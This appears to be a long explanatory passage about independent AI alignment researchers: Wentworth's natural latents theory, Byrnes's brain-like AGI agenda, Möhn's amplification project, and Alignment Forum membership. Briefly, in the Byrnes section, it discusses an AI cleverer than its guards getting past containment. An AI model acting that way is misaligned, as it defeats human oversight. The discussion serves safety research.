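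### Natural latents

The hypothesis as stated is too vague to prove. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state part of it mathematically. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might see in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by a latent variable, a quantity in their model that they do not observe directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers.

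The answer is that her latent must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. You can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help you predict the state of a distant one. The redundancy condition in the 2025 paper requires that you can recover the latent from any single part. Wentworth earlier used a weaker version, which requires only that you can recover it with any one part left out. The two versions are the same when there are only two parts, since leaving one out leaves only the other.

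The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. The exact case with two parts has a short proof. Suppose you can compute R from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Then the two computed values of R are also independent given M, yet they are always equal. This is possible only if R does not vary once M is known, so M determines R.

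Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, so Bob's determines hers, as the guarantee requires. Only a latent that satisfies redundancy gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves no further connection between the parts, or he could choose X₂. Alice's latent must therefore follow from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

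The result also holds when its conditions are only approximately met, which is necessary for it to apply outside textbook examples. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in mediation and redundancy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The uncertainty left after translation is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

### An example with 2,000 coin flips

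In their worked example, Carol does not know how biased a coin is and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because if Carol knew it, she would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The majority result of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because Carol can read it off the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. A coin that favours heads will normally produce a majority of heads both times.

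She is likely to guess wrong only if the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. There is about a 6 per cent chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, in which case the majority is close to a toss-up and carries about one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore roughly 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The mediation error is zero, so the theorem guarantees that a person who knew the bias would have at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority result. Tracking the errors more carefully reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

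The majority result is not a natural latent, because it leaves out much of what the batches have in common. If the first batch has 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but she could not predict that from "mostly heads" alone. The bias comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

How one divides the data matters. A single coin flip gives little information about the coin's bias, and the error bound gets worse as the number of parts increases. For 1,000 rolls of a die, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* therefore suggests grouping the first 500 and the second 500, since either half gives about the same estimate. The mathematics does not determine the grouping, and the right choice is far less obvious for a neural network than for a die.

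### What remains unproved and untested

These theorems are sound, and one reader has published a different, information-theoretic proof of the central one in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. But the theorems cover only part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. They describe what a natural latent guarantees where one exists, and many pairs of variables have none. They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to divide the world into them, so they don't apply to a person and an AI on questions where their predictions differ.

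Only an informal argument supports the broader conjecture that many kinds of mind will converge on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that each part contains in full, which should suit a system that cannot depend on any single input. Both points are plausible, but neither proves that a network trained in the usual way will use natural latents.

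The paper contains no experiments on AI systems. Its evidence that networks share concepts with humans and with one another comes from other people's work, including studies that find recognisable concepts inside language models and a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that argues that different networks are converging on common representations. These findings fit the hypothesis but do not show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Today's networks also learn from similar human-made text and images, so the similarity may come from the data.

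In the summer of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a related theorem that turned out to be wrong. They claimed that if a latent is resampled, meaning replaced with a fresh random draw based on the observed data, the new latent still approximately satisfies redundancy. About six weeks later, the researchers Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the proof dropped a term that does not always shrink to zero, and they produced a counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80 per cent likely that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

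On 31 October Lorell (2025) acknowledged the mistake and gave a replacement proof, which covers mediation as well as redundancy. It measures error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the pair had used in nearly all their earlier work. Both are standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The theorems about Alice and Bob do not depend on the faulty result. Gillen and Harwood have continued with the open question of whether a natural latent that involves some randomness always implies one that is computed directly from the data and is almost as good. Harwood describes the question in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*.

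### Forecasts and progress

In 2021 Wentworth expected to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to interpretability. He also expected the field to have a workable paradigm in about five years, and gave his whole plan a better-than-even chance of working in time.

The algorithms took longer. According to *The Plan* (2024), the biggest problem with the mathematics until late 2023 was that it handled approximation badly, and natural latents more or less solved this. Wentworth and Lorell then turned to the gap between theory and practice and decided to build a product, since users would tell them whether the theory worked. In the 2023 conversation with Habryka, Wentworth had said he hoped products would give more useful feedback than other people's comments on the technical work.

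In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth writes that the pair's main focus has moved from natural latents, which he calls a foothold, to finding the next one. He says the theory can indicate which high-level variables matter but offers little guidance on how to represent them or what laws connect them. It also provides no efficient way to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. He understands even less about how a network comes to store the structure of its environment, which he calls "a wide open area". Four of the five years in his forecast had passed by then, but he reported no product and was still looking for basic tools.

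Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole area has one to ten full-time equivalents and names four researchers, including Wentworth and Lorell. A software engineer joined them full time in January 2026 and found that a few hours of explanation from Wentworth provided about a week's worth of material to study.

### What the critics say is missing

The comments on the 2025 update contain some severe criticism, much of it from people who admire Wentworth. One commenter thought he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, which was therefore too simple and "probably basically useless". This commenter, who had studied some linguistics, thought natural latents lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular object and a category like "tree". The commenter recommended studying many individual words closely and generalising slowly instead.

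Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. Many separate ideas go into an economy, and probably into a mind's system of concepts too. The reader guessed that some 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. An earlier reviewer credited him with good intuitions and a willingness to tackle the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming on close inspection.

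Commenters also disagreed about whether the plan would work even if the theory were finished. Critics said that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so might not be natural for an AI. They also doubted that an AI would have a single place to insert a new goal, since a person's values are spread across habits, principles and relationships. Another commenter replied that people can easily work out what they would do with different goals, and that this suggests planning is at least partly separate from goals. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle the question.

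The same critics rated Wentworth highly in other respects. The one who doubted the theory was useful ranked his philosophical writing on alignment third among all authors, and the one who made the comparison with an economy thought he was very probably among the ten people who had publicly shown the best understanding of the subject. These are personal opinions, but they suggest that his influence rests partly on his essays about how to do research and would survive even if the work on natural latents failed.

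### His advice and the warnings in reply

Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no idea what was holding the field back. His remedy came from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth thought applicants should be able to name the most important problems in alignment and explain how they planned to solve them. He guessed that a large majority of those who gave clear answers got funded, although there were other ways to get funding.

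Wentworth advised bringing in knowledge that the field lacked, because an idea that needed only programming and some machine learning had probably occurred to somebody already. He quoted Adam Shimi's remark that most people who try to go in a new direction end up in the most obvious one.

Wentworth advised newcomers to then write all of this up in public. He wanted them to give the reasoning that had actually led them to choose the problem, and to put examples before the general explanation, because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. He expected most newcomers to win their grants through such posts. Habryka had told him that applicants should write the application itself like an email explaining their plans.

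He aimed the guide at people who already had the necessary skills, which probably meant graduate-level knowledge with or without a degree. He thought the field had recruited too many undergraduates and too few older people with broad technical backgrounds. He guessed that someone with the background he had in 2018 who knew what they wanted might be ready for a grant in a few months.

Several readers thought the guide could harm people it did not suit. One said that some people long for the imagined life of an independent alignment researcher, as this reader once had, and might take financial or career risks that were too great for them. Steven Byrnes, who had kept an ordinary job until he secured new funding, said that others might not have the time or energy to do the same. Another experienced researcher warned that anyone working alone must judge for themselves every day what is good and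 what is worth doing. As a test, this researcher suggested skimming a range of research agendas and deciding which look promising and which one could contribute to, and said that people to whom they all look the same are probably not suited to independent work.

The reader who had just given notice at work had enough savings for about three years, and planned to try the subject for eight weeks and then apply. Wentworth replied that eight weeks was short for achieving anything and that 12 to 16 was more realistic, which would mean three or four months without pay. He added that a write-up of the process would matter more than the results.

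### How much was due to independence

Independence let Wentworth spend years on a question that had no agreed method, drop a line of work when it stalled, and post half-finished ideas without first turning them into papers. *Natural Latents* appeared almost six years after his first grant. An employer might have tolerated such a long wait, but few organisations in 2019 were hiring people to choose their own problem. MIRI was the most likely employer, but he thought it had been asking slightly the wrong questions.

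Much of what made Wentworth fundable came earlier. He knew the mathematics before he applied, and had been writing for the same readers while he still had a salary. A year without a grant would have been much harder for someone without savings or data science experience. The MIRI summer programme gave him contacts whose opinions the fund's managers already trusted, and MIRI researchers vouched for him again in 2021. A newcomer who followed his guide exactly would still lack most of these advantages.

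Wentworth also did not work alone for long. He had an apprentice by the end of 2021 and a regular collaborator by 2023. It took two outsiders, Gillen and Harwood, to find the mistake in the resampling proof, which they could do because the work was public and they were willing to go through it line by line. Most independent researchers did not have readers who would check their work this closely.

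## Steven Byrnes and Richard Möhn: two applicants the fund turned down

Most people who applied to the LTFF in 2020 received no grant. Two of them, Steven Byrnes and Richard Möhn, have described what happened next. Byrnes was a physicist in Boston with a job and children, and Möhn was a programmer in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Neither lived near an organisation that did alignment research, and neither wanted to move, in Möhn's case for family reasons. Byrnes found another funder within months and still works on alignment. Möhn gave up in March 2020 after trying for four years.

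### Byrnes: from hobby to full-time work

Byrnes took up alignment in March 2019 as a hobby, his fourth intense internet hobby. He had little free time and hardly knew the field, but thought he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. He started by preparing a short talk summarising the subject for beginners, because he found it easier to study something when he had a use for it. He gave the talk once and failed to find another audience.

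Then he posted some original ideas on LessWrong, but they turned out to be bad. He had some different ideas and wrote about those in his spare time for about a year before he applied to the LTFF.

The fund turned Byrnes down but told him exactly what he would need to reapply. With so little time, he found the advice hard to follow. After the refusal, his application circulated among other funders, and he was still slowly working through the advice when an offer came. He announced on LessWrong that Beth Barnes and the CEA donor lottery were paying for a year of full-time research. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and the winner of a draw decides where the whole sum goes.

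He left his job and began in March 2021, about nine months after he had started looking for money. Another researcher funded by Barnes welcomed him in the comments and was pleased at how different their projects were. Barnes was evidently open to different kinds of research, which helps explain how an application rejected by one funder could succeed with another.

### An AI that learns as the brain does

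Byrnes asks what would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if it worked like a human brain. He uses AGI to mean a system that could do what people and societies do, such as inventing new technology or founding and running a company. Nobody has built one on the brain's principles, but he wants a plan ready in case somebody does.

In a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes said that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, runs learning algorithms. He calls these areas the learning subsystem. In his view, they start out more or less random, and a newborn's cortex does little of use. Over a lifetime they learn to see, speak, move and plan.

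Byrnes calls the hypothalamus and brainstem together the steering subsystem. They contain specific rules built in by evolution, such as producing goosebumps when the body is cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones when it is time to vomit. He compares these rules to the dull code a large company uses to decide which form to attach to which client's file.

Some of these innate rules supply rewards, such as a positive one for eating when hungry and a negative one for stubbing a toe. The learning subsystem then works out how to get more positive rewards and fewer negative ones. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples of the right answer. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a version in which one component chooses what to do, another predicts how well it will turn out, and both draw on a learned model of the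 world. Nobody has yet invented the exact algorithm, but it is in the same broad family as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which got a reward of plus one for winning.

The argument for why this matters to AI safety has several steps:

- A powerful learning algorithm can acquire almost any knowledge or skill, but what it tries to achieve depends heavily on its rewards.
- The programmers of a brain-like AGI would therefore have to write a reward function, the piece of code that decides what counts as good.
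- Some choices are obviously terrible, such as rewarding the system for the size of a bank account. Others look fine until someone thinks through what a very capable system would do to get the reward. Byrnes knows of none that is obviously good.
- Humans also run on innate rewards, yet many of them are kind and follow social norms. Something in the steering subsystem must help to produce this, and it might be possible to find out what.

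Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from emotion concepts, which people learn by noticing patterns in their own feelings and which vary between cultures. Programmers therefore could not simply copy the word "compassion" into the code. A drive is more like a circuit in which two particular signals in the hypothalamus, when active together, switch on a third. Byrnes once looked for evidence that rats feel spite, in the sense of making a flexible effort to hurt another rat. He found none, though he did find evidence of compassion. He thought it quite possible that he had missed evidence of spite or that nobody had measured it.

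Byrnes also needs to show that motives matter more than restrictions. He uses a distinction between motivation control and option control from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Option control means limiting what an AI can do, for example by keeping it off the internet. Byrnes would use it as an extra layer of protection, but does not think it is enough by itself. If an AI wants to do harm and is cleverer than its guards, the guards have to block every route, and testing it in a sealed environment reveals a limited amount about it.

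### How far the agenda has got

Byrnes publishes an annual review of his work. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes two possible solutions he has had in mind since at least 2022. One is to plant desires that people approve of in an AI at a particular moment, and hope it keeps them as it learns more and discovers new options. The other is to use reward functions that would give the AI something like human social drives. He now thinks these are two points on a single spectrum, and that both have severe, possibly unsolvable problems.

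The first plan has to deal with an AI whose ideas change, because a desire that seems harmless at the start may have quite different effects once the AI has concepts that its designers never considered. Byrnes wrote two posts about this in 2025 and was not sure afterwards that he still agreed with everything in the second. For the other plan, he had spent years working out how compassion and norm-following might arise in the brain, and he published a sketch of an answer at the end of 2024. At the end of 2025 he did not know what an AGI with such drives would do, and he planned to work on that question in 2026.

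Byrnes compared his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud, though he was pleased to be in a different part of it from the year before. He had found it much easier to work out how the brain does things than to use that knowledge to make an AI safe. He was proudest of having better understood how a system trained on rewards could avoid becoming a ruthless optimiser. His stated goal for 2026 was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove it unsolvable, or at least to make progress towards either. A solution would have to include pseudocode for the reward function and the training environment, and an account of what developers could test in advance.

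None of this has been directly tested by experiment, and it is hard to see how it could be before brain-like AGI exists. The case for the agenda also rests on a forecast. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, would level off before they became powerful enough to be really dangerous. He pointed out that ChatGPT could not found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business. These models have become far more capable since then, so the forecast looks less secure than it did in April 2025. Byrnes acknowledged that he might be wrong and did not want to draw people away from foundation-model safety. He preferred to recruit people who were not yet working on AI safety.

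Byrnes has kept writing frequently, publishing 19 posts on LessWrong from January through August 2026. They include a new version of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, a post about ultraviolet light and cancer, and, in July, a long set of notes on alignment through human-like social drives, the question he had planned to work on that year. Several posts concern language models, and in one he argues that these still get most of their abilities from imitating text rather than from reinforcement learning.

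### Who pays Byrnes now

Barnes's grant to Byrnes turned out to be bridge funding. Since August 2022, his research has been supported by the Astera Institute, a California foundation set up by the billionaire Jed McCaleb. He is a research fellow there and still lives in Boston. Because he now has an employer, he is no longer strictly an independent researcher, but he told the podcast that he does mostly independent reading and research, which seems to be the part that mattered to him.

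The arrangement is a little awkward, because Byrnes would much prefer AGI to arrive later, and McCaleb has pledged a billion dollars to an effort to build it, with another $600 million for neuroscience. Byrnes declined to explain on the podcast why he thinks foundation models have limits, in case he was right and gave the people building AGI a useful idea. Astera thinks progress on AGI will be better if researchers share their insights. It is recruiting machine learning researchers and engineers to work out what current systems lack by studying biological intelligence. The programme, described in Astera's *Neuro & AGI*, also has a branch for AI safety, and Astera acknowledges a real risk that AI could destroy what people care about.

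Byrnes tries to avoid this problem by studying the parts of the brain that he thinks matter a great deal for safety but very little for building AGI. This is reasonable as long as that distinction holds. If it does not, research into how the brain's rewards work could help Astera's engineers build a capable system before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### Möhn's four years

Möhn began in April 2016, three years before Byrnes, as a research student at Kagoshima University. He ran experiments on interrupting reinforcement learners, which an operator might need to stop mid-task, and spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He started implementing a planning algorithm, hoping to impress the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, and be hired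 there. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a non-profit research group. Ought did not hire him, but he improved a program it had written.

That program was based on Paul Christiano's idea of a person answering a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Möhn left his part-time job in December 2018 and wrote his own version of the program. Christiano paid him for a total of nine months between January 2019 and January 2020.

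In July 2019 Möhn wrote himself a job description and asked LessWrong readers to check it. *Job description for an independent AI alignment researcher* (Möhn, 2019) follows the layout of an ordinary job advert. The holder reports to "nobody", or in a sense to funders, mentors and people who give feedback. The duties include finding research questions, carrying out projects, publishing results, helping less experienced researchers, and making sure the money does not run out. The entry requirements include the ability to handle taxes, insurance and bookkeeping, to cope with uncertainty and financial stress, and to complete novel projects with little supervision, a skill that many PhD programmes spend years trying to teach.

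While reading Christiano's posts, Möhn wrote down 23 project ideas. For each, he named a topic, the question he hoped to answer about it, and what the answer would help him and his readers to understand. He recalled in *Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions* (Möhn, 2020) that he asked readers to vote on five of the ideas and picked number 23 as his main project.

### The project on overseer failures

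The idea concerned iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI on questions too hard for a human to answer directly. In each round, a human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the AI, and combines their answers. This step is called amplification because the overseer and the copies can do more together than one copy can alone. Developers then train the AI to produce the combined answer by itself, which is called distillation. Copies of the improved AI assist the overseer in the next round, where the questions are harder.

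Möhn wanted to know what happens if the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. *Announcing the Farlamp project* (Möhn, 2019) describes the aim as finding out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. Farlamp stands for failures in RL-based amplification, where RL is reinforcement learning.

Möhn hoped to learn whether the method needs reliability amplification, which means deliberate checks to reduce errors, in practice. The answer is not obvious. If each easy question has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and a hard question needs ten right answers, the hard question goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. If the AI then learns to copy those faulty answers, the next round starts from a worse position. But if the overseer asks each easy question three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong majority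 is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03 per cent, and ten such answers give a failure rate of only about 0.3 per cent. Real errors are often not independent, since copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, so experiments could reveal things that this calculation leaves out.

He planned to convert the code that Christiano and colleagues had written from supervised learning, in which the AI learns from example answers, to reinforcement learning. He would then introduce overseer failures, measure the results and write a paper. Later he decided to try the failures in the existing version first, which was easier.

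He did not finish either step. When he announced the project, he was still working through an introductory machine learning textbook and had not started the code. Christiano was due to evaluate his progress in December or January. By the time he stopped, he had written an analysis of the problem, a plan for the conversion, and a report on first experiments in which he trained a very small model on easy tasks. The question was sensible, but these experiments did not answer it.

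### Money, time and everything else

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, posted on 12 March 2020, Möhn drew a diagram of what an independent researcher needs and how those needs depend on each other. He put funding first because it makes the rest possible. Funding gives the researcher time to study and do research. Study produces the knowledge needed to get results, and results persuade funders to continue.

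Relationships are part of the same circle. Other researchers can comment on drafts, answer technical questions quickly, offer collaboration or computing resources, and encourage an applicant. They can also vouch for him. The LTFF and the EA Foundation's fund both refused Möhn. He thought that his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to keep paying him, and that he did not know the people who could have convinced the two funds of his potential.

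Living in Kagoshima made it harder for Möhn to build relationships. He did not meet alignment researchers in his ordinary week, so he had to travel to summer schools and conferences to meet them. He missed the best of these and felt he could not spare the time or money for the others. To avoid missing more, he started a public calendar of upcoming alignment events. He then got a place at AI Safety Camp in Toronto in 2020, where the organisers chose his research proposal for one of the teams. The camp might have given him the contacts he needed to get funding, but he could not find the money to support himself from March to May, when it was due to take place.

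He had settled on $5,000 a month, half the rate Christiano had advertised in 2017. This sounded like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. He had to pay his own social insurance from it and save for periods without income. He also had to do his own accounts and taxes, which took time away from research.

He blamed other things besides money. He studied Japanese, did sports and needed about eight and a half hours of sleep a night, and he admitted to "dawdling", which he got under control only at the start of 2020. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about writing good software and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which were skills the field rewarded.

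When a reader told Möhn that others were struggling in the same way, he said that more funding would have broken all the circles in his diagram. There is some reason to doubt this, because nine months of funding had already given him time, and he had spent much of it on machine learning basics that he was studying for the third time in his life. More money would have let him continue, but perhaps still without anyone telling him what to study.

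### The Remote AI Alignment Writing Group

In October 2019 Möhn tried to create some of the missing company himself. In *Looking for remote writing partners for AI alignment* he invited one to three other junior researchers to a weekly video call, lasting 15 minutes per participant. They would discuss each other's questions, review outlines and drafts, and keep each other disciplined. He took the idea from *The Craft of Research*, a handbook for students, which says that a writing group helps most people chiefly because it is easier to meet a schedule when you have to report to somebody.

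When a reader asked what level of knowledge he expected, he said he would try it with anyone and stop if it did not work. He described his own knowledge of machine learning, mathematics and research as rather low.

The group grew to four members and then shrank to two, who used the meetings to explain parts of their research to each other. Möhn studied amplification, and the other member studied impact measures, following Alex Turner. Möhn thought the meetings were still worthwhile, because a friend's question could expose a gap in a member's understanding before a stranger found it in public. He advertised the two free places, remarking that the meetings evidently suited some people and not others. The group ended some time in 2020.

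A call like this can make a week of working alone less lonely, and it gives people practice in explaining themselves. It is less likely to catch a serious error or show that a member is working on the wrong thing, because nobody on the call knows much more than the others. Möhn later said that in early 2016 he had needed a mentor, someone patient who had an hour a week for a call and would decide how the relationship should work, because he would not have known. He still did not know how to find such a person.

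Byrnes was also far from most of his colleagues, but he has had much better readers. In his 2025 review he credits a coworker, Seth Herd, with catching a critical mistake in a draft, which led him to rethink and rewrite it completely. Sceptical questions from a commenter, Sharmake Farah, prompted two other posts. Jeremy Gillen, one of the two researchers who found the error in Wentworth's resampling proof, also reads his drafts. Byrnes has said that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He thinks long written exchanges have always been central to intellectual progress, and cites Darwin, who wrote about 7,500 letters.

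So distance affected the two men differently. A person who can get good written comments may hardly need to live near anyone, but living far away is much harder for someone who does not yet have work that experienced people want to comment on, and who might learn more from sitting next to them.

### Möhn's changing diagnosis

Möhn went on revising his account after he had left, and dated each addition:

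- On 26 March 2020, two weeks after the original post, he decided that his biggest strategic mistake had been to aim for results and jobs from the start. If he had spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, he thought, he would have produced results faster in 2019 and might have kept his funding.
- On 28 April he added that a mentor should have noticed the gap and told him to spend a year or two studying whatever he liked about AI.
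- On 9 December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine after all, if he had stayed in one area instead of beginning from scratch each time. Perhaps he should have chosen type systems and programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant.
- On 25 May 2021 he noted that staying in one area would also have let him keep building relationships with the researchers in it.

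These explanations partly conflict. According to the first, he did too little machine learning, and according to the third, he perhaps should not have picked machine learning at all. The third seems more convincing because it accounts for more of what happened. Between 2016 and 2020 he worked on interrupting reinforcement learners, a planning algorithm, a program for delegating questions, and amplification with unreliable overseers. He chose at least one of these projects to win over a particular employer, and his job search also interrupted his research because a single application could take up to a week. The idea about programming languages was plausible too, since the LTFF had already funded Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's work with type theory.

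A commenter agreed that Möhn had been wrong to look for immediate results, but disagreed that looking for a job had been a mistake. They thought he had searched too narrowly and could have spent a year or two as a machine learning engineer at an ordinary company before joining a safety team. Möhn agreed, and could not remember why he had dismissed that option.

### Why one stayed and the other left

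The clearest difference between the two is income. Byrnes kept his salary until the new grant was certain, so he had no gap in employment. When the fund turned him down, he was disappointed and had lost some evenings, but he could go on writing while someone else read his application. Möhn had given up his part-time job more than a year before the two funds refused him, and his only regular funder had stopped supporting him. He did not have to leave the field, though. He considered going back to part-time work while he filled the gaps in his knowledge, but found that he no longer wanted to. After four years of doing what he thought he should do, he preferred to do something he enjoyed.

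Their formal training was also very different. Möhn had finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades. Byrnes had a physics doctorate from Berkeley and three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and had then spent about six years at Draper, a non-profit laboratory, working on algorithms and system design for projects ranging from atomic clocks to brain-computer interfaces. He had to learn neuroscience by himself, but this background had given him long practice in finishing research. Wentworth managed without a doctorate, but he knew the mathematics before he started, whereas Möhn had to learn his subject on grant money with an evaluation approaching.

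Byrnes soon settled on the brain, and each piece of work prepared him for the next. He had false starts too, but they were blog posts written in his free time, and his income did not depend on them. This may explain why the two men drew apparently opposite lessons about early output. Byrnes found that having something to produce helped him study, but Möhn found it a distraction because what he had to produce was meant to get him hired or funded.

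Both wrote in public, and Byrnes gained supporters that way without asking for them. By the time he announced his grant, regular LessWrong readers knew him from his posts and comments, and one replied that they had occasionally been plotting ways to get him funded. Möhn, whose most popular LessWrong post is the one about leaving, published project ideas, plans, analyses and requests for partners. These were useful to other beginners but gave a fund manager less to judge him by.

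Möhn had one very good contact in Christiano, who was among the best-known alignment researchers and gave him advice as well as money. But once Christiano stopped funding him, that support was not enough, since any other funder would want to know why it had ended. Byrnes needed only one person to say yes, and had not yet had a funder stop paying him.

Byrnes and Möhn differed in whether they kept a day job, whether they studied one thing, and how much they wrote, so there is no way to tell which difference mattered most. Everything known about the refusals comes from the two men themselves. The LTFF publicly explained why it made grants, but not why it refused them, and Byrnes doesn't say what the fund advised. Möhn changed his mind about his own case several times in fourteen months, which is to his credit but also shows how uncertain such explanations are.

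Luck must have played some part too. When Möhn's post cited the management writer Jim Collins, a commenter quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that comparing successful and unsuccessful firms is largely comparing lucky and unlucky ones. Möhn accepted the warning but replied that people cannot just "noodle around" and expect to be lucky. Both points apply to Byrnes. His year of posts gave other funders something to find, but somebody still had to forward his application, and Barnes had to have money to give away at that moment.

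The two cases do show that someone could have a career in alignment away from the research hubs. Funders also disagreed about the same people. Christiano backed Möhn when two funds would not, and Barnes backed Byrnes when the LTFF would not. Applicants therefore had good reason to try more than one funder, and a refusal from the largest was weak evidence that a person had nothing to offer.

Some people who left the field later came back. One reader told Möhn that they had given up on alignment around 2005, become a software engineer, and returned in 2017 to do research as an unpaid hobby. Möhn took a software job outside AI safety soon after his post, when the pandemic had made him less willing to risk his income. He still coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp that winter, and he seems to have come back to the field since. His LessWrong profile carries a recruitment notice for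 a remote job at Ashgro, a charity that handles accounting, grant management and personnel for AI safety projects, and Ashgro names the new employee's manager as Richard. In 2020 he had told a reader that he still had something to contribute to alignment, probably in software, process and management, and that other people were better at the mathematics.

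## Getting read on the Alignment Forum

Independent researchers had no colleagues to show a draft to, so they depended heavily on the Alignment Forum for readers. It succeeded the Agent Foundations Forum, a site started around 2015 for one theoretical approach to alignment. The founders of the new site wanted to bring in researchers with other approaches. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, a test version opened on 10 July 2018 and the launch followed on 29 October.

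In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described a hub for technical research and said that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to get started. To help them, the team asked established researchers to write three introductory series of posts, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Habryka also sat on the LTFF's committee, so he helped run both the researchers' main place of publication and their main source of grants.

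The founders chose a website over a journal. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the site team's guide from August 2021, argued that immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking gave the field its best chance of developing good standards. It called the ratings "peer review", with the quotation marks in the original. By then several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of 4.5 comments per post, though the comments were very unevenly spread.

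### Who could post

In August 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, the same range as at its launch. Everyone else wrote on LessWrong, where a forum member or an administrator could promote a post or comment to the forum. The author could then reply on the forum to comments on it. Everything on the forum also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could join the discussion.

Each site kept its own karma, the points that readers give by voting. After a first promotion, a non-member could earn forum karma and vote with it. Full membership was much harder to get. Working on alignment professionally was not enough, and the team usually waited until several members were excited about a person's work. It advised aspiring members to keep posting good material on LessWrong.

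Readers could therefore infer less from a post's appearance on the forum than from publication in a journal. Members could post without anyone else looking at their work first. For a nonmember's post to appear, at least one member or administrator had to think it belonged there, but nobody had to check a proof or repeat an experiment. According to the site team, a few members did nearly all of the promoting, and one member recalled promoting the occasional comment but never anyone else's post. A high score showed that readers liked a post, though some might only have skimmed it.

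A post's absence from the forum was even weaker evidence. According to one comment under the guide, the forum was meant to be a place where researchers could trust that everything would interest them, even if that meant leaving out some good work.

### Peter Hase's complaint

The best outside account of these rules comes from Peter Hase, a PhD student working on interpretability rather than an independent grantee. In August 2020 he began a long review of the subject, with summaries of 70 papers. Owen Shen, who was already a member of the forum, joined him, and they finished it in April 2021.

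In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase (2021) wrote that he had applied to join three times and never got a reply. He got answers only because Shen knew a moderator. In April, after more than six months, he learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team promoted them. As a non-member he could not reply to comments on his own review, so Shen posted it and handled the responses. When Hase asked again later, a moderator turned him down, then acknowledged that nobody was responsible for admitting members.

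Hase said that none of this troubled him much personally. He worried more about how it would look to other machine learning researchers, many of whom already considered the field fringe. To comment on its main forum, they would first have to post on a site about rationality and hope that somebody noticed.

A member of the site team apologised and explained that the application form only collected information for future rounds of invitations. Membership was "more similar to being a curator, instead of an author", because every member could promote other people's work. Most people with posts on the forum were not members. When the team was setting up the site, almost all the researchers they spoke to had said they would not take part in an open forum because the comments on such sites were so poor. The team had also considered trial memberships, but expected people to be angry when a trial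 ended badly.

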